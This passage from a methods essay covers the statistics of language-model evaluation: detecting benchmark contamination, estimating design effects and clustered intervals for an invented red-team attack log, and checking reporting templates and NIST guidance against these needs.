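The placebo also adds error, because its result depends on how the reference items happen to be divided. In the apparently significant comparison, this variation had a standard deviation 1.31 times that of the original null distribution. Including both sources of variation makes the distribution √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65, times as wide. This raises the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reports no detection. The placebo corrects a real bias, but an analyst who treats its result as exact will raise too many false alarms.

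### Reasoning models after further training

Training after a leak can weaken the traces that detectors look for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long solutions before answering. They leaked half the questions of six benchmarks to a model early in training and measured how well ten detectors could tell the leaked half from the other half. They then trained the model on questions unrelated to the benchmarks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, and measured again.

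The average AUROC of a detector based on the model's prediction error fell from 0.75 to 0.61. LiRA, which also uses a reference model's probabilities, started highest, at 0.89, and fell to 0.80. Five other detectors started between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than guessing. Three of these hardly changed, and the other two fell by 0.05 and 0.06. The leak still raised the model's score. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same later training but no leak.

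Detection is still possible after the fall in AUROC, but it takes more items. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a drop from 0.75 to 0.61 means that nearly six times as many items are needed for the same power. For a complete leak, the formula for m gives about 38 items instead of about 7, and it tends to underestimate the number needed. A benchmark with 500 independent items would still be large enough, but each of the two AIME competitions in the study has only 30 questions. The AUROC for a single AIME competition is also very imprecise. With 15 questions in each half, its standard error is 0.11 for a detector that does no better than chance.

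Wang and colleagues found that, in models that already reasoned well, training on half of the questions raised confidence on both halves by a similar amount, and most detectors performed close to chance. This violates the assumption that a leak leaves the model's behaviour on clean items unchanged. They suggest that the models learned reasoning that transfers to similar questions instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, some of the gain may be real improvement on questions of this type, but comparing the two halves would miss the leak either way.

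### What each result allows an evaluator to say

| Result | A justified statement | An unjustified statement |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, with a suitable comparison set | The model's outputs on these items differ from those on matched clean items, and a leak is the likely reason | The leak raised the score by a certain amount |
| No alarm, with high power against a stated leak | A leak of that size and form would probably have caused an alarm | The benchmark is clean |
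| No alarm, with low or unknown power | The test didn't settle the question | The test found no leak, so the score is reliable |

Low power also makes alarms less convincing. Suppose 10% of benchmarks have leaked and the false-alarm rate is 5%. About 68% of alarms are real if the test has 95% power, but only about 29% are if it has 18% power, because the weaker test finds fewer leaks and raises just as many false alarms. If the comparison set is unsuitable, even a tiny p-value shows only that the two sets differ.

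A range for the leaked share is more informative than "no contamination found". Suppose the detector in the first example flags 50 of 500 items, as expected for a clean benchmark. At the 5% level, this result doesn't rule out a leak of nearly half the items, or of all 500 if the design effect is 4. An evaluator who reports this range doesn't need to decide how much power is enough.

The statement should also name the kind of trace the test could have found. Braun notes that when a linear probe finds nothing, the model may still store the information in a form the probe can't read.

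### Combining weak tests

A defender of these tests can reply that evaluators can use several together. Detectors make different assumptions, so one may catch a leak that another misses. Zarzecki and colleagues take a similar but more cautious view. They consider open records of the training data the most reliable evidence and statistical tests a useful complement.

The defender is right if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose four tests each have an expected excess of 0.7 standard errors, the same as for the 20% leak. The average of their results has an expected excess of twice as many standard errors, which raises the power from 18% to about 44%. The evaluator has to combine the results into one test, because reporting a leak whenever any of the four raises an alarm would increase the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

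The four tests' errors may be correlated, which would make the tests a cluster. If the correlation between their results is 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so the four tests count as about 1.3 independent tests and the power is only 21%. An evaluator who assumed independence would also have a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

The results for reasoning models suggest that similar detectors often make correlated errors. Three of the ten detectors, all based on the probabilities of the model's own tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.73 before reinforcement learning and 0.58 after it. Reinforcement learning weakened all three, so three negative results from them would be little better evidence that a benchmark is clean than one. Detectors that use the same comparison set can likewise all raise the same false alarm.

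Contamination tests work better in combination when they look for different traces. Braun's probe found no reliable sign of PIQA after 50 copies, whereas the order test gave overwhelming evidence for every test set that Oren and colleagues planted at least ten times. The order test would fail if the questions had leaked one by one, but a comparison of scores on old and new questions might still detect the inflated scores. That comparison could miss a leak that all its reference models share.

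An evaluator can measure the correlation between tests by running them all on benchmarks the model can't have seen and counting how often their false alarms coincide. For detectors that score individual items, it is simpler to average each item's scores across detectors and compare the suspect and clean sets in a single permutation test. Shuffling whole clusters of related items between the two sets preserves the correlations between detectors and between those items, so the false-alarm rate stays correct as long as the clusters in the two sets are exchangeable.

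## An audit from the raw log to the reported interval

The checks for copied runs, related prompts and leaks depend on one another, so an evaluator has to apply them in a sensible order. Copied runs make the prompts in a log look highly correlated, so estimating ρ before removing the copies gives the wrong value.

| Step | What it needs | How the result affects later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the unit | The sentence the report will print | Determines which parts of the log count as a sample |
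| 2. Record the origin of each row | Source, template, seed, operator and shared state | Without these records, the evaluator must infer clusters from the text |
| 3. Remove copied runs | Seeds and full responses | If the runs are separate, keep them all and average them by prompt |
| 4. Group related prompts | Prompt texts and template labels | Merge copies, and put related prompts in one cluster |
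| 5. Test for residual correlation | Successes per cluster, or results from many models | A large ρ makes the number of clusters matter more than the number of prompts |
| 6. Test for leaks | The model's probabilities, or fresh prompts | A leak shifts the rate, so replace the prompts and return to step 4 |
| 7. Choose an interval | The number of clusters and of successes | With few clusters, look for outside evidence about ρ |
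| 8. Report what remains untested | Missing records and weak tests | May require a narrower claim |

### From 3,000 attempts to 540 prompts

Suppose a red team has 12 attack templates with 50 variants each and sends every prompt to a model five times. Of the 3,000 attempts, 600 succeed, so the per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. The naive error bar, which treats all attempts as independent, is ±1.4 points.

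The team must first decide what to claim. It wants to estimate how often prompts from templates of this kind succeed, so it treats the 12 templates as a sample rather than a fixed list. The unit of analysis is one distinct prompt.

According to the records, two operators wrote six templates each, every attempt started from a clean state, and all five runs of each prompt used the same seed. The five responses to each prompt are identical, so the distinct-response ratio is 0.2, and the shared seed confirms that they are copies. The team therefore keeps one run per prompt, which leaves 600 rows.

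Next, the team compares the prompts, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. In each template, five prompts repeat another one. Merging the duplicates leaves 45 prompts per template, or 540 in total, of which 108 succeed. The team also compares the templates, using shingles to detect shared wording and embeddings to detect similar meaning. If two templates were rewordings of each other, the team would treat them as one cluster.

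These are the successes among the 45 prompts from each template:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

Comparing the variance between templates with the variance within them gives a ρ of 0.10. The design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.10 = 5.4, so the effective sample size is 540/5.4 = 100.

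| Stage | Number of results | Half-width of the error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 3,000 attempts | 1.4 points |
| Copied runs removed | 600 prompts | 3.2 points |
| Duplicates merged | 540 prompts | 3.4 points |
| Clustered by template | 100 effective | 7.8 points |
| Adjusted for having only 12 templates | 100 effective | 8.8 points |

The last row replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.20, the value from the t-distribution for 12 clusters. The larger multiplier allows for the error in estimating the variance between templates from so few templates. The half-width would be 3.2 points for a claim about these 12 templates only.

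### How certain is the figure of 100?

The templates' success rates clearly differ. Tarone's overdispersion test, which checks whether the counts vary more than a single success rate allows, gives a Z of 9.9. But 12 templates are too few to estimate ρ precisely. A standard calculation, which treats the template averages as roughly normal, gives a 95% interval for ρ from 0.04 to 0.27, so the effective sample size could be from about 42 to 190.

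Removing template 12 alone lowers the estimate of ρ from 0.10 to 0.06. Even if the estimate had been zero, values of ρ up to 0.04 would have remained plausible, and a ρ of 0.04 gives a design effect of 2.8. With so few clusters, a small estimate of ρ doesn't justify returning to the naive error bar.

The team can't estimate operator-level dependence because it has only two operators. If both use the same few ideas, the 12 templates are related and 100 is too high. The team also can't compute Q3, the residual correlation between two items across many models, because it tested only one model.

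### Looking for leaks in an attack log

A leak usually raises a benchmark score, but it can lower an attack success rate. If a developer has trained the model to refuse these particular templates, the model will look safer than it is, because new templates may still work. The direct check is to write new templates of the same kind, keep them private and compare the success rates.

Suppose the team writes 12 new templates with 45 prompts each, and 24% of these prompts succeed. The difference of 4 points has an error bar of about ±12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. This design has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 16 points. The team should report that the check couldn't rule out a moderate leak.

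### Comparing the corrections

Miller's clustered standard error for this log is 3.8 points. Multiplying the variance by 12/11, a common correction for few clusters, raises the standard error to 4.0 points.

Another method is the cluster bootstrap. A program draws 12 templates at random from the 12 in the log, allowing repeats, and keeps all 45 results from each. It calculates the success rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares this with the hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the results within each cluster and usually gives wider intervals. In this log, the extra step raises the standard error from 3.8 to 4.2 points. Part of that increase is double counting, because chance variation among prompts already contributes to the differences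 between template averages.

The evaluator has to choose which levels to redraw. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate software. Within each application, it redraws the scenarios, then the settings of the environment, then the individual runs. According to the paper, redrawing only the runs would greatly understate the uncertainty because it misses differences in difficulty between scenarios. The method doesn't redraw the applications, so its intervals apply only to the applications tested.

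The method of generalised estimating equations (GEE) starts with a working assumption about the correlation within clusters, for instance that every pair of prompts from a template has the same ρ. It uses this assumption to weight the clusters, but calculates the standard error from the observed differences between them, so the standard error is still valid in large samples if the assumption is wrong. With equal clusters, GEE gives the same average and essentially the same standard error as Miller's formula. With unequal clusters, it gives less weight to each prompt in a large cluster. If ρ is 0.1, a template with 90 prompts gets only 9% more weight than one with 45.

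A Bayesian hierarchical model assumes that the templates' success rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the rates. It needs a prior for how much the rates differ between templates.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Problem with few clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 3.8 points | 12% to 28% | Too narrow |
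| The same, corrected for 12 clusters | 4.0 points | 11% to 29% | Relies on roughly normal template averages |
| Cluster bootstrap | 3.8 points | 13% to 28% | Too narrow |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 4.2 points | 12% to 29% | Counts some variation twice |
| GEE, equal clusters | 3.8 points | 12% to 28% | Too narrow without a correction |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior | The prior can dominate |

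The corrected clustered standard error is a sensible default for this log. It would fail if no attempt had succeeded, because every template would then have a rate of zero, and all the methods in the table except the Bayesian model would give an interval of zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty* proposes adding an artificial cluster before redrawing, which may prevent this. Otherwise the evaluator needs a beta-binomial bound calculated for several values of ρ.

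### Simulations with few questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The CLT (central limit theorem) justifies the usual error bar when there are many independent results. For each benchmark size, they drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, simulated 200 sets of results from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

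Even when the questions were independent, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on a 100-question benchmark. In another simulation, each cluster of questions had its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall accuracy. There, neither the naive interval nor the one from Miller's clustered standard error was reliable for small benchmarks. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model with clusters gave intervals that contained the true accuracy about as often as stated at every benchmark size.

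This is good evidence against using the clustered standard error on very small benchmarks, but the Bayesian model had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for the overall accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals stayed close to the ideal, but these checks didn't vary the distribution of the correlation.

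That distribution favours strong clustering, with an average ρ of about 0.6 and values below 0.1 in only about one in 8,000 draws. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about logs with weak clustering. Using the same prior on the invented log would raise the estimate of ρ from 0.10 to about 0.2 and probably widen the interval.

### A hierarchical framework from the UK AI Security Institute

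*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for Bayesian hierarchical models of evaluation results. The models can represent several levels, such as repeated answers to an item, items in a benchmark and benchmarks in a domain. They also use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups. The shift is largest for groups with little data, whose own averages are least reliable.

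In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated scores were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as the better figure, but it measures something different from the plain average because it gives each domain equal weight.

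A hierarchical model accounts for dependence only at the levels the analyst includes. The reasoning questions came from two benchmarks, one of them RACE-H. The published model has no level for RACE-H's passages and treats questions within a benchmark as independent. This probably matters little for RACE-H, since Miller found a design effect of only 1.2, but the same omission would be serious for DROP.

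Another example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten runs per task and model. On most tasks, the runs either all passed or all failed, so a binomial model with one shared rate fits poorly. Luettgau and colleagues use a beta-binomial model instead.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the framework makes more work for the analyst, who must choose priors and check that the sampling program has converged on a stable answer. The choice of prior matters most when there are few clusters. For differences between domains, they use a prior that puts the spread below 0.2 on the log-odds scale with 95% probability; for differences between tasks, they use a wider one. Using the domain prior for the 12 templates would pull ρ down from 0.10 to roughly 0.02. Bowyer and colleagues' prior would give a value about ten times as large from the same data. An evaluator with few clusters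 should therefore report the result under more than one prior.

Their rule for declaring two models equal is also risky. If one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the models perform equivalently. But a model with very few results has a wide interval that can easily contain another model's narrow one, so the evaluator would treat a lack of data as evidence that the models are equal.

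*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap and two methods that ignore clusters. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This is an advantage when runs are expensive, but partial pooling makes estimates more stable by design, so their stability does not show that they are accurate.

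### Planning the number of sources

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by using more sources from the start. Qiu gives a formula for the variance of a score based on R sources with V items each. With one answer per item, and leaving out the terms for separate difficulty levels, it is

Var(score) = (1 − R/T) × σ_b²/R + (1 − V/N) × σ_w²/(RV)

Here σ_b² is the variance between sources and σ_w² is the variance within them. T is the number of sources available and N is the number of items available in each. The brackets reduce the variance when the sample includes a large share of the available sources or items. If the sample includes every source, the first term is zero.

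More items per source reduce only the second term, while more sources reduce both. For the invented log, σ_b² is 0.016 and σ_w² is 0.144. If many more templates and variants are available, the standard errors are:

| Design | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 templates with 45 prompts each | 540 | 4.0 points |
| 12 templates with 90 prompts each | 1,080 | 3.8 points |
| 24 templates with 45 prompts each | 1,080 | 2.8 points |
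| 54 templates with 10 prompts each | 540 | 2.4 points |

Spreading the same 540 prompts over 54 templates helps far more than doubling the number of prompts from the original 12.

The formula is standard in survey research. Qiu's contribution is to test whether variances estimated from earlier results can predict the precision of a later evaluation. The first test used 250 templates derived from 100 school mathematics questions. Qiu estimated the variances from 15 of the questions and predicted how much the typical error would grow if 100 problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. The predicted factor was 3.49, and the factor measured on the other 85 questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

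The simple design effect predicted a factor of only 2.77. The comparison design, with one problem from each of 100 templates, was more precise than the simple formula assumes because it used a large share of the available templates, including 40 of 85 at one difficulty level. Planners therefore need to know both ρ and how many sources exist.

The second test used public results from 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Qiu estimated the variances from 10 of them and predicted the precision of the other 119. For a typical submission, the predictions were within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. Estimating the variances from three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using 10. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

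ρ varied more among individual submissions, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so an evaluator should estimate it again once the new results are in. Because the mathematics test used only one model, it doesn't show that ρ from one model can be used to plan an evaluation of another.

Earlier results can also improve the interval after an evaluation. With 10 templates, the cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score in only 85% of draws. That fell to 53% with tasks from two repositories and to zero with one, because every redraw was the same. Widening the naive interval with a ρ from earlier data raised these figures to between 93% and 95%. If earlier logs of similar attacks had given a ρ of 0.15, the invented log's effective sample size would be 71 and the interval's half-width would be 9.3 points.

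This correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The widened intervals contained the true value in 85% of draws with 20 templates and 76% with 10. A ρ estimated from single attempts may therefore not give a reliable interval for the chance of success over several attempts, which many red teams report.

Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. In the mathematics test, such a pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. A pilot is worthwhile only if the evaluator will use the estimate several times or already has the results.

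### What the report should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for red-team tests that produce no harmful output. Most of the fields also suit tests with some successes. The most useful fields for judging dependence are the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and successes in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size and an interval adjusted for clustering. Kaur also asks for an exact interval on the original counts, which runs from about 17% to 24% for 108 successes in 540 prompts. Readers can compare the two intervals to see how much the clustering matters.

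One field in the template needs a correction. The template defines m as the number of responses per prompt and uses the same m in the formula for effective sample size, but elsewhere in the paper, the m in that formula is the average cluster size. A red team that sampled one response per prompt and followed the template literally would set m to 1, so its effective sample size would equal its number of prompts, however few prompt templates it had used.

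A completed report for the invented log could look like this. The template has no separate fields for the number of clusters or untested dependence, but readers need both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success rate of prompts from templates of this kind |
| Trial unit | One distinct prompt |
| Trials and successes | 540 and 108, from 3,000 rows with 600 successes |
| Responses per prompt | One, after removing four copies |
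| Clusters | 12 templates with 45 prompts each |
| ρ | 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Effective sample size | 100, with a range from about 42 to 190 |
| Adjusted interval | 11% to 29%, by clustered standard error with a correction for 12 clusters |
| Untested | Dependence between templates by the same operator; leaks that change the rate by less than about 16 points |

Developers rarely publish this information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents included the information on dependence needed to interpret such a rate.

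### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on benchmark testing, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft groups its practices under choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention contamination or dependence between items.

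NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, deals with dependence more directly. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which include many hierarchical models, and applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the method can separate the sources of variance and estimate the difficulty of each item. An evaluator could add a term to account for templates. But the method is not a reporting requirement, and estimating an item's difficulty doesn't show whether the item leaked.

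Red teams have less guidance. AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing, including automated testing, and does not cover how to interpret results. A team with a log like the invented one therefore has to rely mainly on the research literature.

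### Costs and ways to misuse the audit

An audit gives the analyst new choices, some of which can produce a more convenient result. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if the upper end of the interval is below 25%. In the invented log, the interval ends at 23.4% if the analyst treats the 540 prompts as independent and at 29% if the analyst clusters them by template, so the model meets the condition only under the first method. The team should therefore write down the clusters and the method before it sees which attempts succeeded. If it discovers a new connection later, it can report the interval with and without accounting for it.

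Grouping after the fact can also make an interval too wide. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The correlation was large because some subjects and levels are harder than others. It isn't evidence of shared sources, which the benchmark doesn't label. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, the ordinary interval contained the true score 99% of the time. An analyst who groups prompts by how often they succeed will find a high ρ in almost any log.

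Merging prompts that differ in substance can destroy evidence. A one-word difference may change a request so much that the model rightly refuses only one version. The team can have a second person read a sample of the merged pairs without seeing the results. It can also calculate the rate before and after merging. In the invented log both rates are 20%, so merging changed only the error bar.

Publishing the audit can expose a private test. With the templates and source files, a developer could train a model to pass, and outsiders could reuse the attacks that worked. Readers can check the interval without the prompts, because the table of successes for the 12 numbered templates is enough to recalculate ρ, the effective sample size and the standard errors. But someone with access to the prompts has to check whether the grouping was right. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold private test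 sets under controlled access, and such a body could also check the grouping.
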